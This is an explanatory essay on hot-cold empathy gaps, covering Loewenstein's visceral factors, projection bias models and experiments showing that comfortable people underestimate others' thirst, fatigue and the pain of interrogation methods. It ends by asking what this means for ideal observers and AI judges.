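# Hot-cold empathy gaps: how people misjudge others' pain and cravings, and what this means for ideal observers and AI judges

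## What an empathy gap is and why it matters for moral judgement

An empathy gap is the error people make when they misjudge how strongly a feeling or bodily state affects someone because they are not in that state themselves. People underestimate hunger when they have just eaten and pain when they are not in pain. Psychologists and behavioural economists have studied the error since the 1990s, at first mainly to explain why people break their own resolutions. It also matters for ethics and law, because whoever has to decide how bad an experience is will usually not be going through it.

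Suppose an official who slept well last night must rule on whether keeping a prisoner awake for 48 hours inflicts severe suffering. The file records the number of hours and may include a doctor's note, but it doesn't establish how bad the second night is. The official has to imagine that, drawing on memories of a few late nights. If the official underestimates the suffering, the ruling can be wrong even though the file is accurate and the official is honest.

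In *Torture in the Eyes of the Beholder*, McDonnell, Nordgren and Loewenstein discuss the methods the CIA used in its secret prisons, which included waterboarding, sleep deprivation and confinement in a dark box with an insect. The public dispute was mostly about whether these methods were torture, and hardly about whether torture is permissible. Some lawyers thought torture was easy to recognise because it provokes a gut reaction in anyone who hears of it. McDonnell and colleagues reply that this reaction is unreliable. In their experiments, people who were tired, cold or socially isolated judged methods that inflict the same state more harshly than comfortable people did. Administrators and judges are rarely in such states when they rule, so McDonnell and colleagues see a risk that the law uses too narrow an idea of torture, though this extends their findings from experimental participants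 to courts. They also describe a separate bias, in which officials read the definition of torture more narrowly when their own country feels threatened. An empathy gap doesn't require that motive, so even a perfectly disinterested official could have one.

### Hot states, cold states and the direction of the error

*Visceral states* are bodily or emotional conditions that push a person to act, such as pain, hunger, thirst, craving, fear or fatigue. In *Out of Control*, George Loewenstein (1996), an economist and psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, calls them "visceral factors". He defines them as states that feel good or (usually) bad in themselves and that change how much a person wants one thing relative to another. Hunger, for example, is unpleasant and raises the value of food. He distinguishes these states from tastes, which change slowly and tend to stay changed, whereas thirst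 comes and goes with circumstances. Whether someone would be better off with different tastes is an abstract philosophical question, but it is obvious that people are better off out of pain. This second difference is the one that matters for ethics, because it makes visceral states a direct part of how well a life is going.

Visceral states such as pain and craving influence people more as they intensify, and the kind of influence changes too. Loewenstein illustrates this with sleepiness. A slightly sleepy person sensibly goes home early, a sleepier one stays in bed through the alarm and regrets it, and at the extreme people fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to. Attention also narrows towards the present, oneself and whatever would bring relief. So a prisoner on his second night awake has different priorities from a rested man, as well as an unpleasant sensation, and the official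 has to imagine both.

A person experiencing a visceral state is in a *hot state* with respect to it, and a person not experiencing it is in a *cold state*. The labels are relative to a particular visceral state, so an official who skipped lunch but slept well is hot with respect to hunger and cold with respect to lack of sleep. Neither label describes how kind someone is, and "empathy" in "empathy gap" means how well someone understands a state they are not in, regardless of how they feel about the person in it.

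The error runs in two directions. In a *cold-to-hot empathy gap*, someone in a cold state underestimates the force of a hot one, as the rested official may do. In a *hot-to-cold empathy gap*, someone in a hot state overestimates how strongly a person in a cold state feels the same pull. The Association for Psychological Science's *Our Estimates of Food Value Run "Hot" and "Cold"* uses the familiar example of hungry grocery shoppers, who overvalue food that they will eat when they are no longer hungry.

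Researchers usually name an empathy gap by putting the judge's state first and the state being judged second, but some papers reverse the order. McDonnell and colleagues use "hot-to-cold" for a calm evaluator's underestimate, which Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, would call "cold-to-hot". Readers comparing papers therefore need to check first which party is calm.

Researchers have documented the cold-to-hot error more often than the hot-to-cold error. In *Changing Places*, Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) suspect that this reflects its practical importance for addiction, sexual arousal and other behaviour in the heat of the moment, so the imbalance is weak evidence that the hot-to-cold error is rare. Loewenstein does think the cold-to-hot error does more harm. He said in an interview that Social Science Space published as *George Loewenstein on Hot and Cold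 Affect* (2022), "The worst mistakes we make are when we are in a cold state".

In many experiments, researchers ask a hot group and a cold group to predict the same thing and infer a gap from their disagreement, because the two groups cannot both be right. But the disagreement doesn't show which group is wrong, or by how much. To find out, researchers also need to compare the predictions with the responses of people who are actually in the situation.

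### Whose state is under judgement

People may be judging their future self, their past self or someone else, and the evidence differs a good deal between these cases.

As an example of people misjudging their future selves, Loewenstein cites a 1984 study by Christensen-Szalanski, who asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. A majority said they would rather avoid it. Once labour and its pain had begun, most of them changed their minds, including women who had given birth before. Christensen-Szalanski attributed the reversals to impatience, the tendency to give immediate relief more weight than anything later. Loewenstein objects that growing impatience should have led at least some women to change their minds shortly before labour, and none did. The objection is fair, but a change of mind doesn't necessarily mean the original forecast was wrong, since a woman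 could foresee the pain correctly, hope to bear it, and then be unable to.

People can misjudge even their own past selves, though they went through the experience. Irena Scherbakowa, who interviewed hundreds of victims of Stalin's terror, told Loewenstein about people who had confessed to invented crimes or betrayed friends after interrogators made them stand for hours or kept them from sleeping. Years later, they could no longer understand why they had given in, and the memories may have haunted them all the more because the methods looked so mild in retrospect. They were judging themselves from much the same position as the rested official. Scherbakowa's account is an impression from interviews, shared in a personal communication, so it proves little on its own.

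An empathy gap about someone else is called an *interpersonal empathy gap*. The novelist William Styron described one in his memoir of depression, and Loewenstein retells the story. Before Styron's own illness, two severely depressed friends visited him, and he found their behaviour baffling. When he became depressed himself, the people around him didn't understand him either.

Loewenstein extends his account from the self to other people by analogy. His first six propositions describe how people handle their own visceral states, and the seventh says that the same patterns hold when another person takes the place of the future self. In 1996 he supported this step largely with anecdotes. Van Boven and colleagues later gave a reason to expect this. People estimate how another person would react by first estimating how they would react themselves, so an error about the self passes into the judgement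 of the other. The analogy is imperfect because another person can be tougher or frailer than the judge in ways that a future self mostly is not, and can also be consulted. An official can ask a prisoner how he feels, though the prisoner may have reasons to exaggerate or to keep quiet. Evidence about how people predict their own hunger therefore lends some support to claims about how they see the hunger of others, but it cannot replace a direct test.

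Calm people also sometimes overestimate others' pain. Loewenstein mentions Edward Gibson, a vaudeville performer who could not feel pain and who invited a member of the audience to stick 50 or 60 pins into him, up to the pinheads. The spectators were comfortable themselves, yet they imagined pain that he did not feel. A visible injury can evidently make people imagine more pain than there is, but sleeplessness gives them nothing so vivid to look at.

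### Four things a calm judge can get wrong

"Underestimating suffering" covers several mistakes, and a judge can make one without the others.

A judge can be wrong about how intense a feeling is. This is the simplest error and the one most relevant to a legal test of severity. If the official rates the second night awake at four out of ten and people living through it rate it at eight, the official has misjudged its intensity, assuming they all use the scale in the same way.

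Loewenstein points out that people may predict the intensity of a state fairly well and still fail to see what it will make them do. He admits to having watched Olympic speed skaters and wondered why, with so much at stake, they could not keep up their pace, though he surely knew they were tired. His other illustration comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which most people gave a stranger what they believed were powerful electric shocks because an experimenter insisted. When other researchers told people about this result and asked what they would have done, most still thought they would have refused. Vanity might explain that answer, but it is a weaker explanation for another finding Loewenstein cites, that people also underestimated how many others would comply.

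A further question is how blameworthy someone is for yielding. Van Boven and colleagues give the example of a policy maker who does not appreciate craving and so writes rules that exaggerate how far addicts can control their habit. Misjudging the strength of the craving leads the policy maker to misjudge how much addicts are at fault. But blame also depends on how much a strong urge excuses, which is a moral question that measuring the urge cannot settle. Two officials could agree exactly on how sleeplessness affects a man's resolve and still disagree about whether to hold him responsible for the names he gave up.

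The last element is concern, or how much the suffering should matter to the judge. Compassion, meaning concern for someone who suffers, can vary even when beliefs about the suffering stay the same. Loewenstein and Small (2007) suggest that the large sum donated after the Indian Ocean tsunami, much of it earmarked, may have drawn money away from people left destitute by an earthquake in Pakistan a few months later. A donor who gave only to the tsunami victims need not have believed that the Pakistani survivors suffered less.

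People can become better at understanding others' suffering while caring less about it. Someone who is hungry or afraid may understand hunger or fear better, but Loewenstein argues that intense visceral states also make people more selfish. He reports a friend's account of a transatlantic flight during which the plane suddenly dived. Only about half the oxygen masks dropped, and the passengers fought over them, though they all knew how frightened the others were. Exhausting the official for two days might therefore improve the estimate of severity but leave the official caring about little except sleep.

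### From Adam Smith to Loewenstein

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith wrote, "Though our brother is upon the rack", so long as we are comfortable, "our senses will never inform us of what he suffers." Van Boven and colleagues quote this passage at the head of their chapter. Smith thought only *sympathetic imagination* could inform us, by representing what we ourselves would feel in our brother's place. The modern claim is that imagination tends to err too, in a direction that depends on the state of the person imagining.

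That claim in its modern form goes back to *Out of Control*. Loewenstein wanted to explain why people knowingly act against their own interests. His explanation rests on two premises. The first is that a person's current visceral state has a disproportionate effect on what they do. The second is that people give too little weight to their own future and past visceral states, and to other people's.

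He also gave the propositions a mathematical form. Let $v(x, a)$ be the value that a person actually places on a good $x$ when a visceral state has intensity $a$, and let $\hat{v}(x, a)$ be the value that the same person predicts in advance. Take a stronger intensity $a^*$ and a weaker one $a$, and suppose that the person predicts equal value for one good in the stronger state and another good in the weaker state:

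$$\hat{v}(x^*, a^*) = \hat{v}(x, a).$$

Loewenstein's fifth proposition says that when the time comes,

$$v(x^*, a^*) > v(x, a).$$

A rested person might guess that one hour's sleep after two nights awake would be worth about as much as a whole night's sleep after an ordinary day. If Loewenstein's proposition holds, the hour will turn out to be worth more than they guessed. He remarks that prisoners under interrogation may give up years of freedom for an extra hour of sleep, a trade that looks absurd if the hour is worth only what a rested person would predict. He called his statements propositions to stress that they were tentative, and this one gives only the direction of the error, not its size.

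The phrase "empathy gap" came slightly later. In 1996 Loewenstein wrote of an "empathic gulf" in response to the literary scholar Elaine Scarry, who had argued that other people's pain is uniquely hard to grasp because language expresses it so poorly. Loewenstein agreed that the gulf exists but doubted that language causes it. He thought people have the same difficulty grasping hunger, fear and many other states, including their own past and future feelings. Read and van Leeuwen credit a 1998 paper by Loewenstein, Prelec and Shatto with the term "intrapersonal empathy gap" for the version that concerns oneself.

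### The ideal observer

In moral philosophy, an *ideal observer* is an imagined judge who knows all the relevant facts, is impartial, and can imagine the experience of everyone involved. The philosopher Roderick Firth called the power to imagine all of it vividly *omnipercipience*. Ideal observer theories hold that this judge's reactions determine, or at least reveal, what is right. Roughly, an act is wrong if the ideal observer would disapprove of it. The judge has to know what suffering is like because the suffering is one of the facts of the case. A judge who knew how many hours the prisoner had been awake and how badly his hands shook, but not how it felt, would be reacting to only part of what the interrogators did.

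The rested official lacks that power, and the two directions of error suggest that an exhausted official would lack it too. How close can people come to the standard when they judge by imagining themselves in someone else's place, from whatever state they happen to be in? An AI system asked to weigh the same file may have no sympathetic imagination at all. If so, it would lack the one faculty that Smith thought could give us an idea of what the man on the rack feels. Whether that makes it a worse judge depends partly on how badly this faculty misleads the people who have it, and on whether sufferers' own reports can take its place.

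## Why calm people misjudge strong feelings: three explanations

Most people who underestimate hunger or pain have felt both, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation. Researchers have proposed that memory doesn't preserve feelings well, that people's present state distorts their predictions, and that people judge what others feel by first imagining what they would feel themselves. Loewenstein contributed to all three explanations. They could all be true at once, but they differ on when the error should appear and how large it should be.

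### Remembering pain without feeling it

People can call up a tune or a face at will, though in a weaker form than the original. Recalling a visual scene activates many of the brain systems that people use to see one. Loewenstein argues that pain, like most other visceral states, is different because people recognise it instantly when it returns, but few can call it up at will. Someone who is comfortable can remember the facts about a bad toothache while feeling almost none of the pain.

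Much of his evidence comes from a 1993 paper by Morley, who noted that "remembering a pain" can mean feeling it again, remembering what it was like without feeling it, or remembering only the circumstances. Morley asked people to recall a pain of their own and questioned them about the memory. Nobody felt the pain again. Of those who answered, 59% could recall at least some aspect of the sensation, and the other 41% could recall none of it. One person remembered that the pain had got steadily worse but not what it had felt like.

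Loewenstein's sixth proposition is that people gradually forget how much a visceral state influenced them, until their own past behaviour puzzles them. He cites Scherbakowa's interviews and Biderman's analysis of accounts by 220 US Air Force prisoners who came home from the Korean War. Biderman concluded that the prisoners' failure to recognise what was compelling them made the effects of interrogation worse, especially the guilt.

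People may also take a memory that stirs little feeling as evidence that the experience wasn't so bad. Some programmes have tried to frighten teenagers away from crime by showing them life inside a maximum security prison, apparently with the opposite effect. Loewenstein suggests that the teenagers later thought about the prison, felt little, and concluded that it couldn't be so bad, whereas the usual explanation is that they reacted defensively. His conjecture is about how people judge their own future, but an official who recalls a few sleepless nights without distress could reason the same way about a prisoner.

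Some of the evidence suggests that memory for pain is better than this. In several studies, women rated the pain of childbirth from memory, usually by marking a line. In about half of these studies, they recalled the pain accurately or slightly exaggerated it. In the rest, they remembered less pain than they had felt, sometimes much less. Across six studies of amputees, between 12.5% and 79% of those who felt pain in the missing limb reported that it mimicked pain they had before the amputation. Loewenstein notes that these patients were comparing a present pain with a remembered one, so recall bias may have affected their answers. He still accepts that some people may be able to remember pain in the full sense.

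He makes another exception for pains whose cause is easy to picture. Thinking about a dentist's drill or a broken bone can produce immediate dread, and the memory may be worse than the event was. Remembering an insult can likewise make someone angry again years later. The memory account is therefore most plausible for states that don't bring a vivid image to mind, such as sadness or the discomfort of standing for hours.

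The childbirth studies also raise a harder problem for the account. A woman who correctly remembers her pain as eight out of ten can report its severity without feeling it again, and an official ruling on severity might need only that number. The missing feeling causes an error only if people rely on what they can feel now to estimate how bad something was or what it would make someone do. Read and Loewenstein (1999) distinguish a "hot" component of pain, the distress, from a "cold" component, the perception of its sensory effects. Someone could accurately remember that a pain was sharp and on the left side but no longer appreciate how much it mattered.

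Some evidence suggests that people do rely on their present feelings in this way. In the experiments in *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, tired people explained past behaviour, whether their own or another person's, mainly by visceral influences, whereas rested people underestimated those influences and looked for other causes. Forgetting alone would not produce this difference.

### Projection bias: a formula for the error

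*Projection bias* is the tendency to predict that one's tastes in another state will be closer to one's present tastes than they really are. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, the economists Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) propose that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. For example, a person who has just eaten knows that food will be more attractive by evening, but expects too small a change.

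Let $u(c, s)$ be the true value of something $c$ to a person in state $s$. If that person is now in state $s'$, the predicted value is

$$\tilde{u}(c, s \mid s') = (1 - \alpha)\,u(c, s) + \alpha\,u(c, s'),$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The prediction is thus a weighted average of the true value in the other state and the value in the present one. At $\alpha = 0$ the person predicts perfectly, and at $\alpha = 1$ the person expects no change in tastes at all.

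Suppose, for example, that relief is worth 10 to a smoker who is craving a cigarette and 2 to the same smoker when calm, and that $\alpha = 0.4$. The calm smoker predicts that relief during a craving will be worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 2 = 6.8$, which is 3.2 too low. The craving smoker predicts that relief when calm will be worth $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 10 = 5.2$, which is 3.2 too high. The errors are the same size because each is $\alpha$ times the difference between the two true values.

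Loewenstein and colleagues consider this version too restrictive for general use. It assumes that people are as bad at predicting cocaine addiction as they are at predicting thirst, and equally bad in both directions. It also doesn't specify what causes the error, so poor memory could be one reason $\alpha$ is above zero.

The snack experiment in *Predicting Hunger* illustrates the pattern. Office workers predicted their own future tastes by choosing a snack that they would receive a week later, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon. The percentages are the shares of workers who chose crisps, nuts or a chocolate bar over fruit.

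| State when choosing | Would be hungry when eating | Would be full when eating |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

If workers chose according to their true tastes when their current and future hunger matched, the real difference between hungry and full choices was 52 percentage points. Full workers choosing for a hungry afternoon fell 22 points short, which implies an $\alpha$ of about 0.42. Hungry workers choosing for a time when they would be full overshot by 16 points, which implies an $\alpha$ of about 0.31. These are rough calculations, not published estimates, and the share of people who choose a snack only roughly measures how much they value it.

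A similar calculation is possible for predictions about other people. In an experiment by Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein, people given a coffee mug wanted $6.37 on average to sell it, while people without one would pay $1.85. Sellers guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that sellers would ask $4.39, although both groups earned rewards for accuracy. The formula gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.46 for the sellers and 0.44 for the buyers. Reluctance to sell a mug is very different from pain, so these values shouldn't be applied to suffering.

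Fisher and Rangel (2014), in *Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps*, tested whether the gap is the same size in both directions. They asked people to bid for foods they would eat later, and varied how hungry the bidders were both when bidding and when eating. Hungry people bid 20 cents too much for a snack they would eat when full, and full people bid 19 cents too little for one they would eat when hungry. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the errors came from changes in how tasty people expected the food to be and how much weight they gave to taste. Healthiness didn't seem to play a part.

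A later food auction, described in *Assessing Projection Bias in Consumers' Food Preferences*, suggests that the cold-to-hot gap is larger than the hot-to-cold gap. Hungry bidders valued food more than full bidders did, whether they would be hungry or full at delivery, but the difference was greater when they would be hungry. With a single $\alpha$, the two differences should be equal. The snack percentages also suggest a larger cold-to-hot gap, so the near-perfect symmetry that Fisher and Rangel found may not hold generally, even for hunger.

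Knowing about the bias may not remove it. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that someone can know that hungry shoppers buy too much and still believe, when shopping hungry, that they need everything in their trolley. They leave awareness of the bias out of their main model.

### Projecting fatigue onto other people

The formula originally described how people predict their own tastes. In *Failures in Forecasting*, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) extended it to predictions about other people. They assumed that a predictor's estimate of someone else's dislike of the work is a mixture of that person's true dislike and the predictor's own. They tested this in online experiments with 1,566 participants, who counted how often a symbol appeared in a grid of 150 characters. Each round took a little over a minute and was very dull.

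Workers did either five rounds (fresh) or 20 (tired) before stating how many more they would do for a bonus. Fresh workers offered about 10.6 rounds per dollar and tired workers about 6.8. A separate group of predictors did the same task and guessed the workers' average answers, earning 50 cents for each guess that came close. When predictors were as tired as the workers they judged, their guesses were accurate on average. Fresh predictors overestimated tired workers' willingness by about 50%, which would put their guesses at around 10.2 rounds per dollar, as if tiredness made little difference. Tired predictors underestimated fresh workers' willingness by about 21%.

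Fresh predictors made the larger error partly because they didn't yet know what 20 rounds were like. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch attribute roughly half of that error to this uncertainty and half to projection. If they are right, projection alone distorted judgements by similar percentages in both directions, and much of the apparent asymmetry came from inexperience.

Tired predictors, however, had been fresh shortly before, and some had guessed the fresh workers' answers accurately at that time. When Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch asked these predictors the same question again after 20 rounds, they lowered their guesses by about 19%, which made them less accurate and reduced their expected earnings. This is hard to explain by forgetting alone, since they had already given a good answer and moved away from it because they felt different.

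It also answers an objection, which goes back to the psychologist Robyn Dawes, that projection can be rational. If all I know about a task is how I react to it, my reaction is reasonable evidence about yours. But rational predictors who were now tired would judge fresh workers by how they themselves had reacted when fresh. These predictors relied on their present reaction instead.

Another group of fresh workers predicted their own willingness to work after 20 rounds and overestimated it by about 30%, compared with the 50% error about other people. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch call this difference suggestive. If it holds up elsewhere, studies of people predicting their own feelings will tend to understate how badly people predict other people's. But counting symbols for small bonuses causes only mild fatigue, and the difference may not be the same size for exhaustion or pain.

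### Judging others by way of oneself

People can misjudge others by projecting their own present feelings directly onto them. The *dual judgment model* of Van Boven and colleagues describes a less direct process, in which people first predict how they would react to the other person's situation and then adjust that prediction for ways they think the person differs from them.

Suppose the official imagines a second night awake and rates the suffering at four out of ten, then remembers that the prisoner is a trained soldier and lowers the estimate to three. If the official would have suffered at eight and the soldier at seven, the one-point adjustment was right, but the estimate is still four points too low. Older research on social projection focused on the adjustment. It showed, for example, that students who admitted cheating in exams thought cheating was more common than other students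 did, and that children's guesses about Peter Pan's age tracked their own ages. Van Boven and colleagues argue that when emotions are involved, much of the error occurs earlier, when people predict their own feelings.

They argue that the first error occurs because emotion changes how a person thinks in several ways that a calm person has trouble simulating. It redirects attention, as in the narrowing towards relief that Loewenstein had described. It reduces psychological distance, so emotionally arousing events seem closer and threatening objects can even look physically nearer. It also changes interpretation, so people who have listened to depressing music see more sadness and rejection in other people's faces. Finally, it prepares people to act, as when fear makes them want to escape or anger makes them readier to confront someone.

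People have little introspective access to these changes, even as they happen. A calm person imagining a strong feeling can picture their usual self with an unpleasant sensation added, and miss the other changes. This goes beyond Loewenstein's point about memory, because someone who never noticed how fear altered their attention cannot recall it later.

To test whether people start from themselves when they imagine others' feelings, Van Boven and Loewenstein gave participants a story about three hikers in the Alaskan wilderness who went without food for several days after an encounter with a bear. They asked the participants to imagine what the hikers thought and felt, and 79% explicitly mentioned changing places with the hikers. However, the participants were students at a university known for its outdoor life, so they may have found it easy to imagine themselves in the hikers' place.

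Van Boven and colleagues therefore tested experiences that some participants could never have. They asked 139 students, 95 of them women, to judge how another person would react to a medical crisis. Some read about Tom, a business executive treated successfully for testicular cancer, and others about Sheila, whose son nearly died during a long and difficult birth. After thinking for at least two minutes, the students rated how much they had imagined trading places with Tom or Sheila, from −3 (not at all) to +3 (their main strategy).

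Women averaged 2.17 for Sheila and men 1.73 for Tom. Ratings were lower but still clearly positive when students could not biologically have the patient's experience, at 1.27 for women judging Tom and 0.98 for men judging Sheila. About half the students (52%) listed an experience of their own that they considered similar, such as a serious flu, a boyfriend who cheated or anger at a professor over unfair grading. These students reported changing places more than those who listed nothing (1.85 versus 1.24). Students of the opposite sex to the patient were no less likely to list a similar experience.

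These ratings show that people are willing to use themselves as a guide even when they are a poor one. They don't show that the resulting judgements were wrong, and people can be mistaken when they report their own thinking. Better evidence for the order of the steps comes from a study of gym users, whose thirst after exercise affected their guesses about lost hikers only through its effect on their guesses about themselves.

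### Where the explanations part company

If poor memory is the main cause, the gap should be widest for feelings that are hard to picture and should grow as time passes after the experience. Poor memory explains less clearly why hungry people overvalue food they will eat when full, unless fullness is as hard to recall as hunger. Projection bias predicts errors in both directions, and none when people's own state matches the one they are judging. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch found this pattern on average for fatigue.

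Projection bias also predicts that comfortable people will sometimes overestimate suffering. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which people who were not patients expected life on long-term dialysis to rate 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. In the model, this happens because healthy people imagine dialysis as it would feel to someone who isn't used to it. So the same bias can make an observer underestimate how bad a night of pain is and overestimate how bad years of illness are. Noise may be an exception, since people expect to get used to it but some studies find that they become more irritated.

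According to the dual judgment model, people's errors about themselves should carry over more to others who seem similar to them. O'Brien and Ellsworth (2012) tested this during a Michigan winter by asking people about a hiker lost without food, water or extra clothes. People standing outside in the cold were more likely than people indoors to think that cold would bother the hiker, but not when the hiker held opposing political views.

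Van Boven and colleagues count this result as support for their model, but the result fits the model only if people give little or no weight to how they themselves would feel when they judge someone who seems very different. If people had made a fixed adjustment for political differences, the cold would still have affected their judgments. Judges also don't become accurate just because they stop projecting. An exhausted official might recognise what sleeplessness does to a colleague but fail to apply that understanding to a prisoner he regards as an enemy.

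## Experiments on pain, cold, thirst and fatigue

To test whether how people feel affects their judgments, researchers give two groups the same case and make one group mildly uncomfortable. For example, people might judge confinement in a cold cell while holding an arm in either ice water or warm water. If researchers assign people at random, the groups should differ on average only in how they feel, so a clear difference in their answers must come from that.

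For ethical reasons, researchers can cause volunteers only mild discomfort and can't, for example, keep them awake for two nights. This makes any change in the volunteers' answers more striking, but the experiments can't show how someone in severe pain would judge. Many of them also involve no real sufferer whose experience could show which group was right.

### Thirst at the gym

Van Boven and Loewenstein's 2003 study took place at a campus gym. They approached people who were about to do at least 20 minutes of hard cardiovascular exercise, offered them a bottle of water for completing a short survey, and assigned them at random to complete it either before or after the workout. The survey described three hikers lost in the Colorado woods without food or water. Participants said whether hunger or thirst would be more unpleasant for the hikers, and whether the hikers would have more regrets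 about not packing water or not packing food. They also answered both questions about themselves in the hikers' place. The study therefore covers judgements of other people's states and of the participants' own imagined states, as Van Boven and colleagues report:

| Answer | Before exercise | After exercise |
|---|---:|---:|
| Thirst would be worse for the hikers | 57% | 88% |
| Thirst would be worse for me | 61% | 92% |
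| The hikers would regret the missing water more | 52% | 82% |
| I would regret the missing water more | 61% | 88% |

Exercise raised by 31 percentage points the share of participants who thought thirst would be worse than hunger, both for the hikers and for themselves. The odds of choosing thirst for the hikers were about five and a half times as high among people who had exercised. General discomfort doesn't explain this well, since it would give people no special reason to choose thirst over hunger.

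Participants' predictions about themselves also accounted for their predictions about the hikers. When Van Boven and Loewenstein controlled for the self-predictions in a statistical model, exercise, hunger, and thirst and warmth did not help to explain the predictions about the hikers. The dual judgment model predicts this result. But participants answered nearly identical questions about themselves and the hikers in one short survey, and some may have wanted to be consistent. The researchers also varied the exercise and not the self-predictions, so the statistical model can't prove that people thought about themselves first.

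Another drawback of making people choose between hunger and thirst is that they may choose thirst after a workout because it comes to mind more easily, and not because they think the hikers are suffering more. In *Mental simulation of visceral states affects preferences and behavior*, people who had only imagined being cold or hungry also projected that state onto others who resembled them. So attention to a state may produce part of the effect even in people who aren't physically in it.

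The study also doesn't establish which group was right about the hikers. People can survive much longer without food than without water, which is some reason to side with those who had exercised. But the more dangerous deprivation isn't necessarily more unpleasant at every stage, and the hikers were hypothetical, so nobody could ask them.

### Four experiments on interrogation methods

In *What Constitutes Torture?*, Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein (2011) applied the same design to a question with legal consequences. In each of four experiments, people judged an interrogation method that causes physical or psychological pain, some of them while feeling a mild version of that pain.

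| Method judged | Mild version of the state | Participants |
|---|---|---:|
| Solitary confinement | Being left out of a game | 88 |
| Sleep deprivation | Tiredness at the end of an evening class after a full day's work | 109 |
| Cold cells | An arm in ice water | 73 |
| Standing in the cold | An arm in ice water, or actually standing outside | 67 |

According to *Crossing the Line* (2011), Carnegie Mellon University's press release about the experiments, participants judged how painful the method was and whether it should count as torture. In all four experiments, those who felt a little of the pain rated the method as more painful and were more likely to call it torture than those who judged it in comfort. The published abstract describes the second judgment more broadly, as whether the method was torture or unethical.

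The sleep deprivation experiment is the closest to the case of the official who has to rule on a prisoner kept awake for 48 hours. Its tired participants had only worked all day and then sat through a class, as many people do every week, yet even this made a difference. The experiment is also less likely than the ice water one to have revealed its purpose, because someone who is asked about cold cells while their arm is in a bucket of ice water can probably guess what the researchers expect and may answer accordingly.

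Participants judged the morality of methods used on other people, but several of the pain ratings asked how much pain they themselves would feel. Those ratings plausibly bear on judgements about prisoners, since the gym users seem to have judged the hikers much as they judged themselves. However, a prisoner may be frailer than the participant, or more used to hardship. Prisoners are also frightened and can't leave, while a volunteer can take their arm out of the water at any time, so a rating based on cold alone may miss much of what makes a cold cell hard to bear.

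Feeling cold can apparently also change people's moral judgements for reasons unrelated to how well they understand the victim's suffering. *Cold-hearted or cool-headed* describes experiments in which physical coldness made people's answers to moral dilemmas more utilitarian, meaning they were readier to accept harm to one person for the sake of a greater number. The researchers suspected that cold people felt less empathy, but the drop they measured was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). The utilitarian shift probably doesn't explain the interrogation results, though, because it should have made cold participants more tolerant of harsh methods, and they were less tolerant.

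### Which group is wrong?

Suppose comfortable people rate the pain of a cold cell at five out of ten, and people with an arm in ice water rate it at seven. The two-point difference doesn't show which group is right, or whether either is. The comfortable people's rating may be too low, the other group's may be too high, or both may be wrong. If the true figure is nine, for example, both ratings are too low, though that of the people in ice water is closer.

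If discomfort makes people exaggerate suffering, the comfortable official is the right person to rule on the prisoner, and a judge with toothache should postpone the ruling. But if comfort makes people underestimate suffering, the official's ruling will be too lenient towards the interrogators.

The first three interrogation experiments couldn't settle this. In the fourth, Nordgren and colleagues added people who were in the situation that the others had to judge. These people, who were standing outside in a Chicago winter, rated the pain of the cold at 6.33 on average. Participants with an arm in ice water estimated it at 6.21, and those with an arm in warm water estimated it at 4.60. Nordgren and colleagues concluded that the discrepancy arose because people who were not in pain underestimated the pain.

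The direction of the result is fairly convincing, but the numbers are less precise than they look. The size of the effect depends on how much people within each group differed, as well as on the averages. If the standard deviation was two points, which is typical of ratings like these, and the 67 participants were divided evenly into three groups of about 22, the difference between warm and ice water would be about 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists call large. The 95% margin of error on the difference between any two groups would be about 1.2 points either way, so the people in warm water would have underestimated the pain by somewhere between half a point and three points.

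The same margin applies to the people in ice water. They could have been more than a point too low or about a point too high, so their close match with the people outside may be partly due to luck. Some p-values in the four experiments were also close to the usual 0.05 threshold. With groups this small, a few different participants could have changed whether a result counted as significant.

Projection bias could also explain the match, if it was real, so the match doesn't show that pain gives people insight. If the warm water caused no pain, the formula for projection bias implies that a rating of 4.60 gives the participants' present state a weight of about 0.3, similar to the weights calculated from the snack experiment. People in ice water would project their present pain in the same way. Their ratings would be accurate if the ice water hurt about as much as standing outside, and should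 have been too high if it had hurt much more.

This is consistent with Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch's findings on fatigue. Their study is stronger evidence about judgements of other people because they compared the guesses with choices that other workers had made for money, whereas Nordgren and colleagues could compare only ratings. Someone who feels cold may use the top half of a pain scale more freely than someone who doesn't. This would bring the ratings of the people in ice water and the people outside closer together even if the comfortable group had imagined the cold accurately.

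This alone would not account for the whole result. For that, people in comfort and people in pain would have to mean quite different things by the same numbers. But the fourth experiment tested only one state, in a form mild enough for volunteers to tolerate. Because the group differences ran the same way, it is reasonable to expect that comfortable people also underestimate sleeplessness and isolation, but the experiment doesn't show that they do, or by how much.

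### Pain that has just stopped

Nordgren and colleagues found that people who had felt the cold ten minutes before making their judgement responded much like people who had not felt it at all. Only pain felt while judging made a difference. The study therefore gave no sign that a judge could solve the problem by trying the method before ruling on it.

In the press release, Loewenstein concludes that "people can only empathize with pain when they are directly experiencing it." The experiment can't support so strong a claim, partly because the pain of a brief dip in ice water is easy to forget. The groups in the cold experiments were also small, with at most a few dozen people each. If two groups of 24 give similar average ratings, the true difference between them could still be about half a standard deviation, which is large enough to be useful in a judge.

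The release mentions Erich "Mancow" Muller, a talk show host who had himself waterboarded to prove that it was not torture and changed his mind within seconds. Nordgren presents this as a first-hand example of what the experiments showed. It fits the finding that present pain affects judgment. But if past pain had no effect, Muller should have returned to his old opinion once he was dry and breathing normally, which would be strange. A severe or frightening experience may leave a belief about how bad it was after the feeling has gone.

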